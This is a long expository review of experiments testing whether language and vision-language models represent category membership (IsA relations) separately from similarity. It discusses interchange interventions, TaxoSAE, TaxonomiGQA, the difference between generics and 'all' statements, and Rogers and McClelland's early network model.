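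Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the lists of all the birds because no photograph shows a bird in general. They then compared each object with this average using the same cosine formula as COMPS.

The other measure uses embeddings of word senses instead of words, so the animal "bat" and the baseball "bat" have different embeddings. This measure reflects association as well as likeness. It gives a headlight a higher similarity to VEHICLE (0.82) than a hot-air balloon (0.59), although only the balloon is a vehicle.

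### Eagles, penguins, bees and cabinets

For a category with 28 members, such as BIRD, Rodriguez and colleagues also chose 28 things outside it, the 14 most similar to the category and the 14 least similar. They did this once with each similarity measure, producing two sets of 4,032 pairs. Within each category, they called pairs above the median "high similarity" and those below it "low similarity".

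The four combinations lead to different predictions. The similarities here come from SPoSE.

| Conclusion about | Is it a bird? | Similarity to birds | Using only IsA links | Using only similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagles | yes | 0.95 | accept | most likely |
| Penguins | yes | 0.82 | accept | third most likely |
| Bees | no | 0.92 | reject | second most likely |
| Cabinets | no | 0.08 | reject | least likely |

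Eagles and cabinets reveal nothing about the method, because both strategies give the same answer. Only the penguin and the bee separate them.

Expecting the models to reject the conclusion about bees is slightly odd, because knowing that birds are daxable doesn't tell us whether bees are. The models had to say yes or no, so a moderately high probability of "yes" for bees could be a sensible guess about an unknown property.

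### What the models answered

Rodriguez and colleagues tested four models trained to follow instructions, all now several generations old. They counted an answer as "yes" if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs on which this answer agreed with category membership. They also calculated how strongly the probability of "yes" correlated with similarity.

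| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity, word senses | Taxonomic sensitivity, SPoSE | Correlation, word senses | Correlation, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

When the premise was that birds are daxable and the question was whether robins "have feps", the models correctly preferred "no" in 83–98% of cases, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything.

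Chance is 0.50, but 0.75 is a more informative baseline because of how the false items were chosen. Half the pairs are true, and another quarter are false pairs with a remote item such as a cabinet. A model that rejected only these remote items, and accepted bees along with penguins, would score 0.75 without separating members from similar non-members. Three of the four SPoSE scores are only four or five percentage points above that.

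The correlations also need adjusting. The least similar quarter of the pairs are all false, so even a model that followed membership perfectly would show some correlation with similarity. That correlation would be about 0.43 if members and similar non-members were, on average, equally similar to the category. The results for SPoSE exceed this figure, but those for word senses don't, so they are weak evidence that the models used word-sense similarity.

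Average probabilities provide better evidence that the models used both kinds of information. The models gave "yes" a higher probability for similar items than for dissimilar ones, whether or not the items belonged to the category. But the average was mostly above 0.5 for members and below 0.5 for non-members, regardless of similarity. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which tended to answer "yes" for non-members that were similar according to SPoSE.

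Some answers by Gemma 2 9B illustrate the pattern.

| Premise | Similar member | Dissimilar member | Similar outsider | Dissimilar outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tools (SPoSE) | shovel, 0.99 | hose, 0.76 | spear, 0.55 | ham, 0.01 |
| Sea animals (word senses) | whale, 0.99 | coral, 0.74 | aquarium, 0.42 | rack, 0.05 |

SPoSE similarity to garden tools is higher for a spear (0.81) than for a hose (0.72), but the model extended the property more readily to the hose, the opposite of what similarity alone would produce.

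### Swapping part of a model's internal state

Answers alone can't show whether a model computes membership as a separate step. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal state partway through a question. For each word it reads, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next layer. An interchange intervention copies some of these numbers from one question into another:

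1. Ask a base question to which the answer should be "no", such as whether orchids are daxable if birds are.
2. Ask a source question to which the answer should be "yes", such as whether hammers are daxable if tools are. Save the activations at a chosen layer and word.
3. Ask the base question again, but replace part of its activations with the saved values.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "yes".

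The prediction rests on the hypothesis that the model computes whether B is a kind of A and whether both statements mention the same property, and answers "yes" only if both are true. If the replaced part encodes whether B is a kind of A, the model should now answer the orchid question as though orchids were birds.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the prediction:

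IIA = pairs with the predicted answer ÷ all pairs tested

The base and source questions often have the same answer, in which case the swap should not change the answer. If half the pairs were like this, an intervention with no effect would score about 0.50.

The difficulty is to find the right part of the activations, because a single number may mix several kinds of information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the problem with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

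h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying x₁ from the source should turn the base into (1, 1), so the answer should become "true". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false", because h₁ and h₂ each contain some of both inputs.

These equations rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees. Rotating it back recovers the two inputs as separate numbers. Copying the first number and then reapplying the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the answer is "true", as predicted.

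In a real model, nobody knows the correct rotation. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns one from examples. It adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the predicted effect, and leaves the model unchanged. The swaps then copy a subspace, a set of directions in the activations rather than a set of individual numbers. Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how large the subspace should be. They trained it on 3,000 questions and tested it on 1,018 others.

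### When membership and similarity conflict

The swaps worked best at the end of the conclusion noun, in the middle layers, and at the end of the prompt. They worked poorly at the premise noun, as expected, because the models process text from left to right and the activations at "birds" can't depend on a noun that comes later.

DAS involves training, so it might find a subspace that produces any answers the experimenter chooses. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" and retrained DAS. IIA was always lower with these words than with the real answers, so DAS was not merely learning an arbitrary pairing of words.

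They then took the subspaces trained on all kinds of pairs and tested them only on pairs like the penguin and the bee, where membership and similarity conflict. The table gives the highest IIA across all layers and positions.

| Model | Word senses, all pairs | Word senses, conflicting pairs | SPoSE, all pairs | SPoSE, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
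| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With SPoSE, IIA was 17 or 18 points lower on conflicting pairs than on all pairs, but with word senses it was only 3 to 5 points lower. About a third of the pairs in the "all pairs" column are also conflicting, so the SPoSE gap between conflicting and non-conflicting pairs is larger than 17 or 18 points.

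In another experiment, they trained DAS only on pairs like the eagle and the cabinet, so that a subspace based on either membership or similarity could work. IIA again fell substantially on conflicting pairs for every model and position. When the training examples don't distinguish membership from similarity, DAS evidently finds a subspace that depends partly on similarity.

### Are the two entangled?

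Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. The fall in IIA shows that the subspaces don't carry membership alone. But a subspace that carried only similarity would give the wrong answer on nearly every conflicting pair, so scores of 0.63–0.67 mean that the answers followed membership rather than similarity in most of these cases.

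Part of the fall could also come from the models' ordinary mistakes. Suppose a swap makes the model give the answer it would have given to the source question. If the model is wrong about the bee, the swap counts as a failure, even if the subspace contains exactly what the model treats as membership. Mistral 7B was right on 80% of all SPoSE pairs. Membership and similarity agreed on about two thirds of the pairs. If the model got 90% of those right, it would have got only about 60% of the conflicting pairs right. An IIA of 0.65 would then add little to what the model's answers had already shown. To establish entanglement in the subspace, one would have to compare IIA with the model's accuracy on the same conflicting pairs.

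The similarity measure raises a different problem, because SPoSE already contains much taxonomic information. Zheng and colleagues expected people to group two objects of the same kind when the third was of another kind. Some of SPoSE's 49 numbers look like category labels, for example for animals, food, clothes and furniture. When they assigned 318 objects to 23 categories by copying the category of the most similar object, they were right 84.6% of the time. They also used an object's similarity to the category average as a stand-in for typicality, and this similarity correlated with people's typicality ratings at about 0.55 in the median category (though at −0.14 for animals).

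Rodriguez and colleagues' "similarity to birds" is the same kind of average. Each bird is also part of the average it is compared with, which matters most for small categories such as jewelry. A dissimilar member, then, is roughly an atypical member, and the experiment repeats Sloman's finding that people extend properties less readily to atypical ones.

The non-members have a similar problem. Neither a bee nor a cabinet is a bird, but a bee, like a bird, is an animal. A model that accepts bees more readily than cabinets may be responding to the bee's closeness to birds in the hierarchy and not to any visible likeness. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of models trained on invented categories, points out that "is an animal" is formally just another property that all the members share. If so, overlap between properties and overlap between categories can't be entirely separate.

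This may explain why the fall was so much smaller with word senses. Headlights and aquariums occur in texts about vehicles and sea animals, but they are plainly different kinds of thing from vehicles and animals. The subspaces seem to separate a category's members fairly well from things associated with it, but much less well from things that are nearly the right kind. However, a noisier measure of similarity would also produce a smaller fall. A better test would use both types of outsider for the same category, such as a bee and a nest for BIRD, and use people's ratings to confirm how similar to the category or associated with it each one is.

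### Does the model use the subspace that DAS found?

A subspace may give the predicted answers even if the model doesn't represent the IsA relation there. In a BERT model trained on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entailed the other (IIA 1.00). But they could then split this subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (IIA 0.97–0.98). Copying the subspace copied both words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

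The same could be true here. Source and base questions usually differ in both nouns, so copying only "hammers" into a question about birds wouldn't produce a "yes", but copying both "tools" and "hammers" would. A model that compares the two nouns later would also be sensitive to their similarity, so this explanation could account for the fall in IIA too.

A swap can also produce the predicted output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a small network. In a version with invented numbers, one unit copies the input but doesn't affect the output. A second is always 0, but the output adds twice its value. A third copies the input and is added directly to the output, so it alone normally determines the result. If DAS copies the value along the direction that combines the first two units equally, from a source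 input of 3 to a base input of 1, both units rise by 1. The second unit then adds 2 to the output, which changes from 1 to 3 as predicted, although the third unit hasn't changed.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing every learned subspace with a swap that copies the entire state at the same place, since that swap involves no training. A part can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. For example, if one part moves the answer by 3 and the rest moves it by −2, the whole moves it by only 1. In one sentence they tested, a direction found by DAS moved the answer about 8.5 times as far as copying the entire state did. They trace most of this excess to training that rewards larger effects. A control with arbitrary labels doesn't detect the excess because such a control doesn't measure how much of the effect the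 model itself produces at that place.

Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't examine property inheritance, but the 2024 results show a faint sign of the same problem. Copying the entire final state would reproduce the model's answer to the source question, so IIA would equal the model's accuracy. Mistral 7B reached an IIA of 0.88 with word senses and 0.83 with SPoSE, compared with accuracies of 0.84 and 0.80. The differences are small and come from different sets of questions, so they could be due to chance.

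Two later studies also suggest caution about finding a separate IsA component. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that suppressing the features associated with hypernymy had little effect, which would be expected if models had other ways to get the answer. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) tested whether a swap can change a concept's category without changing its other properties. For instance, if a swap turns Amsterdam from a city into a country, the model should still place it in the Netherlands. DAS worked best of the methods they tried in two Qwen3 models, but it only partly separated category from other information.

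### Similarity has no direction

Unlike the IsA relation, cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reversed the true pairs, so that, for example, the premise was about robins and the question was about birds. Gemma 2 9B changed its answer from "yes" to "no" for 49% of the pairs, Llama 3 8B for 38%, Mistral 7B for 37% and Gemma 2 2B for 24%.

A model that still answers "yes" isn't necessarily making a mistake, because extending a property from robins to birds can be a reasonable induction. But a model that relied only on a symmetric similarity should give the same answer. The changes are therefore some of the study's best evidence that models represent the IsA relation, though they also depend on the wording. Gemma 2 2B went from 24% to 55% with a different prompt.

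The subspaces showed the same asymmetry in some models. Rodriguez and colleagues took swaps that had correctly changed "no" to "yes" and repeated them with the nouns in both questions reversed. At the end of the conclusion noun, swapping the SPoSE-trained subspace produced a "yes" in 7% of the reversed cases in Gemma 2 9B and 77% in Gemma 2 2B. The larger model's subspace therefore carries information more specific than whether two concepts are related.

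### Building the hierarchy into the features

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known hierarchy and trains features to match it. It stacks three sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are strongly active at once. For animals, the lowest level has a feature for each of 18 kinds (such as COW), the next has one for each of six classes (such as MAMMAL), and the highest has one each for vertebrates and invertebrates. Training pushes the MAMMAL feature to be active whenever the COW feature is.

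The activations came from GPT-2 small, which Guo and colleagues had first trained on the relevant facts and IsA links. They then asked about 24 animals that were not among the 18. TaxoSAE identified the right class for 63.9% of the questions, compared with 26.0% for features picked from ordinary sparse autoencoders and 16.7% by chance. When the choice was between vertebrate and invertebrate, the figures were 76.1%, 56.8% and 50%.

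These results show that one can read a hierarchy from the model's activations, but not that the model organises its knowledge that way. In a similar experiment on biographical facts, Guo and colleagues removed the part of the training that imposes the hierarchy, and accuracy fell to about the level of randomly assigned features. In the same experiment, a single autoencoder with features for all three levels identified categories about as well as the stack, but exchanging one of its lowest-level features for another produced the right answer only 5.5% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the stack. The stack's higher levels take the edited output of the lower ones as input, so they update automatically.

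Similarity could also explain how TaxoSAE classified the new animals. Its lowest level usually mistook a pig for a cow, a newt for a salamander and a tuna for a salmon, and the animals in each pair belong to the same class. When the lowest level chose an animal from the wrong class, the next level was right only 31.1% of the time. The new animals included no whales or penguins, for which similarity would suggest the wrong class. But similarity doesn't easily explain some of the errors, since they involved ordinary birds and fish such as sparrows and cod.

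### The missing human experiment

Sloman asked people only about members of the category in the premise, such as robins and penguins for birds. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, it is therefore unknown whether people would treat similar non-members as the models did. Rips and Osherson had tested inferences between categories that don't include one another, but mostly from one specific kind to another, such as from robins to sparrows. These studies leave out inferences from a general category to something outside it, such as from birds to bats.

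Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that membership might determine whether people extend a property, and similarity might determine how confidently they do so. If so, people should rate penguins above bees, even though bees are closer to the average bird on SPoSE. If they relied only on that similarity, they should rate bees higher.

The closest later comparison with people is *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026). It repeated with models an experiment in which children and adults extended a new property to a particular bear most readily after hearing that "all bears" have it, less so after "bears", and least after "some bears". Two models that can process images showed the same order. But the question was always about a member of the category named in the premise, so no one appears to have run the experiment with non-members yet.

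Such an experiment should use both "birds" and "all birds" in the premise, since only "birds" allows exceptions. Anyone who takes "all" literally and knows that penguins are birds should be as sure that penguins have the property as that eagles do.

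## Tests that combine language and pictures

The similarity ratings in the previous section came from people looking at photographs, but the models that answered the questions were trained only on text. A vision-language model also takes pictures as input. Developers often build one by connecting an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, to an existing language model and training the combination on pictures and text. Researchers can compare the finished model with the original language model to test whether pictures change what a model learns about kinds of things.

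### From dog to animal in TaxonomiGQA

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with a test called TaxonomiGQA. They built it from GQA, a collection of photographs with questions and a list of the objects in each scene. Text-only models can't process photographs, so a program turned each list into a written description, which might mention a dog on a yellow surfboard.

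In a question such as "Are there any dogs?", Qin and colleagues replaced DOG with each of its superordinates in WordNet (CANINE, MAMMAL, VERTEBRATE and ANIMAL), turning one question into five. The description mentions only a dog, so a model that answers "yes" to "Are there any vertebrates?" should know that dogs are vertebrates. No other object in the scene may share these superordinates, because a cat, for example, would also make "yes" the correct answer to "Are there any animals?"

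Each of the five positive questions comes with four negative ones, so the dog contributes 25 items. In the negative questions, another concept replaces the dog, as in "Are there any fruits?" The replacement must be absent from the scene and from the dog's chain. It must also suit any adjective in the question. If the question is about white boats, for example, the replacement must be something that can be white.

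| | Positive questions | With four negatives each |
|---|---|---|
| About the original concept | 9,334 | 46,670 |
| About a superordinate | 20,270 | 101,350 |
| Total | 29,604 | 148,020 |

The items cover 1,342 scenes but only 126 chains, with 276 different pairs of a concept and a superordinate. Qin and colleagues found 611 problems in the chains, such as WordNet's classification of a bubble as a kind of ball. They corrected 296 by hand and dropped the rest.

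These rules do not require the negatives to be similar to the dog. A model could reject fruits because they have little to do with dogs, so the negatives are more like the random false concepts in COMPS than the closely related ones. Testing whether a model knows that a dog is a canine, and not just similar to one, would require negatives such as FELINE.

### Three ways to score a chain

A model gets credit for a positive question only if it also answers the four negative questions correctly. A model could, for example, succeed on dogs, canines, mammals and animals but fail on vertebrates.

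| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | all positive questions | 4 of 5 |
| Conditional accuracy | superordinates only, if the model was right about the dog | 3 of 4 |
| Hierarchical consistency | the whole chain, all or nothing | 0 of 1 |

These scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer to a positive question can also be "no". If the dog is brown, the answer is "no" both to "Do you see dogs that are white?" and to its four negatives. According to the published counts of question types, the answer to 40% of the positive questions is "no". A model that always answered "no" would therefore have an overall accuracy of 40% and a conditional accuracy of 100%. Separate scores for the "yes" and "no" questions would be more informative.

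### Do pictures add knowledge or improve its use?

Qin and colleagues compared seven vision-language models with their text-only counterparts. The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs, even though the test contained no pictures. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which did not beat Vicuna. All the models had 7 to 11 billion parameters and are well behind the best current models.

Three of the vision-language models had trained on GQA, so they might have memorized the answers. Without a description, however, all seven models answered only 49–60% of the original questions correctly, compared with 89–99% with one. Training on GQA could still have given the three models practice with questions about scenes, but the advantage was clearest for Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, neither of which had trained on it.

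The finding also held, less consistently, outside TaxonomiGQA. Qin and colleagues gave the same models the questions about daxable birds from the previous section, and the vision-language model did substantially better in five of the seven pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, the vision-language model would win at least six of seven 6% of the time, and at least five 23% of the time. Seven pairs are too few to predict confidently how other models would compare.

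Qin and colleagues tested whether the vision-language models did better because they knew more about categories. They asked the models directly about the 276 pairs, with questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" Most vision-language models scored about the same as their partners, and both scored well. Visual training had also hardly changed how concepts were arranged inside the models. The similarities between a model's internal representations of different concepts correlated at 0.95–0.99 with those of its partner, and their correlation with distances in WordNet was about 0.4 both with and without visual training.

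They concluded that visual training mainly helps a model use the taxonomic knowledge it already has. As further evidence, they examined the representations in Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL as the models processed whole questions. A model was more likely to answer correctly when its representation of "dog" in the description was closer to that of "mammals" in the question than to those of the negatives, and this link was often stronger in the vision-language model. That model's representations of questions with a true superordinate were also easier to separate from those with a false one.

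The evidence that knowledge didn't change is reasonable but limited, because the questions were easy. The false alternatives to "feline" were "vehicle", "fruit", "tool" and "vegetable", which a model can reject with only rough knowledge of what a cat is. Two models that both score well on such questions may still differ in finer knowledge, such as whether a cat is a canine.

The evidence from inside the models is weaker. It comes from one pair of models, which Qin and colleagues chose because its scores differed most. They also used only questions whose correct answer was "no", so that the representations couldn't differ merely because the answers did. This sensible precaution also removed the need for taxonomic knowledge. If the dog is brown, a model that doesn't know dogs are mammals will still correctly answer "no" when asked whether there are any white mammals.

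Even if the improvement in use is real, pictures may not have caused it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that visual training includes additional text, and suggest training a language model on that text alone as a control. Molmo was also trained to follow instructions, while the model it was compared with was not.

One analysis, which Qin and colleagues call preliminary, does suggest that vision matters. Using photographs from THINGS, they measured how much the members of a superordinate category look like the concept in question. Horses look much like other equines, for example, while dogs look little like vertebrates in general. Greater visual similarity went with higher conditional accuracy in the vision-language model (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19). The slope for its text-only partner was 0.23 (standard error 0.17). Only the first slope is statistically reliable, but the difference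 between the two is just 0.29, which is hard to distinguish from chance with standard errors this large.

A later experiment gives stronger evidence that models can get their knowledge of categories from text. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to identify specific kinds of things in pictures, such as parrots, and then had to say whether a new picture contained a bird. The researchers trained only the connection between the language model and the image encoder, leaving both unchanged. The paper reports that the models could identify the general category even when nothing in this training had mentioned it. The connection could not have learned that parrots are birds, so the language model must have supplied that knowledge.

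### "All bears", "bears" and "some bears"

What follows about an individual depends on how the premise is worded as well as on the individual's category. If someone learns about a hormone called T9 and then meets a bear, for example, what they can conclude about the bear depends partly on how the fact about T9 was worded. Gelman, Star and Flukes studied this effect in a 2002 experiment with children.

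| Premise | What it requires | What follows about this bear |
|---|---|---|
| All bears have T9 | every bear has it | it has T9 |
| Bears have T9 | having it is typical of bears | it probably has T9 |
| Some bears have T9 | at least one bear has it | it may or may not have T9 |

Like "birds fly", the middle sentence is a generic, a general statement about a kind that can be true despite exceptions. A generic doesn't simply mean that most members of the kind have the property. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, point out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although over 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it, and reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are. No known language has a word used only to mark generics, the way "all" marks universal statements.

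Adults and children aged four and over extended the property most readily after "all", then after the generic, then after "some". The original experiment used pictures, so Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated it with vision-language models. They also repeated its two pretests, because a model that can't recognise a bear or doesn't understand "all" could fail the main test for reasons unrelated to how it extends properties.

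### Can the model recognise a bear?

The first pretest used five photographs from THINGS for each of 1,222 categories. For every photograph, the model had to confirm the correct category and reject three others. For an aardvark, for example, the similar negative was a cougar, the one from the same general category was a panda, and the random one was stained glass. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the similar negatives at random but gave categories with higher SPoSE similarity a greater chance of selection.

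Each of the four middle columns in the table gives the percentage of categories for which the model answered that type of question correctly for all five photographs. The last column gives the percentage for which it answered all 20 questions correctly.

| Model | Correct category | Random | Same category | Similar | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.5 | 78.0 | 52.2 | 26.6 | 15.0 |
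| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.8 | 90.0 | 79.0 | 58.9 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 98.3 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 75.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.5 | 66.2 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored very well on questions about the correct category, but it often accepted a similar animal as well, which suggests that it said "yes" too readily. A test that asked only about the correct category would have missed this. LLaVA-OneVision had the opposite problem and often failed to confirm what was in the picture.

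Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the best of the ten models, but it answered all 20 questions correctly for only 66.2% of the categories. A single mistake is enough to fail a category, so its accuracy on individual questions was higher. The figures in its row imply that it was between 90% and 98%.

Nine of the ten models did worst on the similar negatives. As in COMPS, the score depends heavily on how the researchers chose the false items. Some of the errors may also be defensible, since many people would answer "yes" if they were shown a photograph of a mug and asked "Is there a cup in this image?"

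### Does it understand "all" and "some"?

The second pretest used small groups of objects. In one item, a table holds 20 blocks, 12 red and 8 blue. The right answer to "Are all of the blocks on the table red?" is "no", but if "some" replaces "all", it is "yes". The pretest had 900 such questions in text and 840 with pictures. Padmanabhan and colleagues made the pictures with an image generator and checked them by hand, rejecting 60 of 200 pairs for faults such as stray coins or a change of colour.

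Unexpectedly, when all 20 blocks were red, many models tended to answer "no" when asked whether all of them were red, and several scored at or below chance on these questions. They did well when the correct answer was "no", so a test without true "all" sentences would have missed the problem. Only Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect throughout. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model at recognising categories, did not qualify for the main experiment.

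Research with children suggests that this pretest is necessary but not sufficient. Leslie and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Hollander, Gelman and Star in which three-year-olds gave the same answers to "Do all shoes have laces?", "Do shoes have laces?" and "Do some shoes have laces?" The same children could correctly say whether all the crayons were in a box. They understood "all" when it applied to a few objects in front of them but not to a whole kind. The pretest with blocks resembles the crayon question, so a model could pass it and still treat "all bears" like "bears".

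### All, then generic, then some

For the main experiment, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose 50 animate and 50 inanimate categories that both remaining models had recognised without error. They combined each with ten invented properties, such as being daxable or having the T9 hormone, and four ways of wording the question. After the premise, the model received a picture of a bear and a question about whether "this bear" had the property. A text-only version used "my bear" instead. This gave 60,000 items with pictures and 12,000 without.

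Both models' probabilities for "yes" followed the same order as people's answers, with and without pictures. The probability after a generic was lower for inanimate categories than for animate ones. Padmanabhan and colleagues connect this to people's tendency to use generics mostly about living things, but nobody seems to have run the human experiment with inanimate categories.

However, the picture adds little because the question already calls the animal a bear. A model could ignore the picture and answer from the text, which would explain why removing the picture made so little difference. If the question had been about "this animal", the model would have needed to recognise the bear.

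The experiment also has no false items, so it can't rule out that the word "all" in a premise may make a "yes" more likely whatever the question is about. Asking about a cougar after "All bears have the T9 hormone" would test this. With the blocks, the models correctly answered "no" to many questions containing "all", which makes a crude preference for "yes" less plausible, but there the word was in the question and not in a premise.

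Padmanabhan and colleagues then examined how Qwen3-VL-8B represents the premises on their own. To separate meaning from wording, they added a second version of each premise, using "every bear", "a bear" and "certain bears". They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each sentence and reduced it to two dimensions to plot it.

From about the 13th of the model's 36 layers, the six types of sentence began to group by meaning, with "every" near "all", "certain" near "some", and "a bear is daxable" near "bears are daxable". If the model responded only to wording, they should have formed six separate groups. The result is good evidence against a simple effect of wording, because "every bear is" and "a bear is" share a singular noun and verb but ended up in different groups. To show that the model also uses these groups to answer, researchers would have to change the internal state and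 see whether the answer changes, as in the swaps described in the previous section.

### "All ducks lay eggs"

The bear experiment suggests that adults distinguish "all" statements from generics, but it used an invented property, so participants knew of no exceptions. Leslie and colleagues tested familiar properties with well-known exceptions. They asked 56 English speakers whether they agreed with sentences such as "Ducks lay eggs" and "All ducks lay eggs". The second sentence is false because male ducks don't lay eggs.

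| Example | How many members have the property | Accepted as a generic | Accepted with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers have stripes | nearly all | 96% | 78% |
| Lions have manes, ducks lay eggs | a minority | 85% | 51% |
| Cars have radios | most | 82% | 13% |
| Pit bulls maul children | very few | 77% | 14% |

The percentages are averages over about a dozen sentences of each type. People accepted false "all" sentences about half the time when the property seemed to belong to the nature of the kind, as laying eggs does for ducks. They seldom did so for cars having radios, although the share of cars with radios is larger than the share of ducks that lay eggs.

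Participants might have taken "all ducks" to mean all species of duck, or only the females. Leslie and colleagues therefore told another group that there were 431 million ducks in the world before asking about all of them. Acceptance fell to 30%, so these readings may explain part of the effect. In a further experiment, people paraphrased the sentences, and hardly anyone mentioned species or females.

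Ignorance doesn't explain the rest. Another 40 people also judged sentences such as "Male ducks lay eggs", and rejected 84% of them. People who did the main task first accepted 50% of its false sentences with "all", while those who did it second, and so had just thought about male ducks, still accepted 32%.

Leslie and colleagues propose that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, and that people sometimes judge a sentence with "all" as if it were a generic. On this view, adults occasionally do what the three-year-olds did with shoes. The proposal would also explain why people accept "All sofas have backrests" but not the same sentence about uncomfortable handmade sofas. They would be treating the first as a generic, which allows for unusual sofas.

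### What counts as true in an answer key

This complicates any test that labels property sentences as true or false. Property norms consist mostly of generics, because someone who writes "lays eggs" under DUCK is describing the kind and not every duck. The sentences in COMPS are also generics. "A robin can fly" is a generic in the singular, like "a bear is daxable". The label "true" can therefore mean that nearly all members have the property, or only a minority.

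"Ducks lay eggs" is not true of every duck, which matters when a test asks about an individual. If a model learns that Daffy is a duck and gives a fairly low probability to "Daffy lays eggs", that probability may reflect the chance that Daffy is male. An answer key that applies "ducks lay eggs" to every duck would count this as a failure of property inheritance, even though the model's answer would be better than the key's.

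Asking people to confirm each sentence with "all" would not fix the answer key. With acceptance at 51%, a majority vote among five judges on whether all ducks lay eggs would be close to a coin toss. More judges would make the result more stable, but it could just as well be wrong.

It would help to record how many members of a category have a property, and Bell and Quillian's 1969 format already had a numeral for this. With such figures, a researcher could check whether a model's confidence about one duck is reasonable, but could not tell which generics people accept. Every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs, yet "ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false. An answer key would need to record both the frequency of the property and whether people accept the generic.

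Minimal pairs avoid part of the difficulty. To rank "A lion has a mane" above "A tiger has a mane", a model needs only to associate manes more with lions than with tigers, so it doesn't matter that lionesses have none. TaxonomiGQA avoids more of it, because its superordinate questions depend on what kind of thing is in the scene, and a male duck is a bird even though it doesn't lay eggs.

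## Training language models on an invented hierarchy

The models in the previous sections learned about ducks, bears and birds from huge collections of text whose contents the experimenters could not control. To find out where hierarchy-like behaviour comes from, researchers can instead train a network on facts they invent.

### A network without links between categories

In 2004, the psychologists Rogers and McClelland described a small neural network that generalises as if it had a hierarchy, although it has no links between categories. They adapted it from one by Rumelhart. It learns about eight living things: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. The table shows how the network processes one input, "canary can", layer by layer.

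| Layer | What the units stand for | What happens for "canary can" |
|---|---|---|
| Item | one living thing each | the canary unit is on |
| Relation | "is a", "is", "can" or "has" | the "can" unit is on |
| Representation | nothing individually | the eight units form a pattern for the canary |
| Hidden | nothing individually | the units combine that pattern with "can" |
| Attribute | one attribute each | "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" come on |

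"Bird" and "animal" are attributes too, so the network can classify a canary as both. But they are separate outputs with no connection between them, and the network doesn't use either one to infer that a canary has skin.

The weights, which are the strengths of the connections, start out small and random. After each input, the training procedure compares the output with the correct answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After 50 passes through the facts, the eight representations still look alike. By 100 passes, the animals differ from the plants, and by 150, the birds differ from the fish and the trees from the flowers.

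The network can also infer properties of new kinds. Rumelhart gave his version only the fact that sparrows are birds. Without changing the weights, the procedure searched for a representation that would turn on "bird". The representation it found resembled those of the robin and the canary, so the network also turned on "wings", "feathers" and "fly", and to a lesser extent "red" and "sing". This inference relies on similarity, although it looks like the one about the muffelet.

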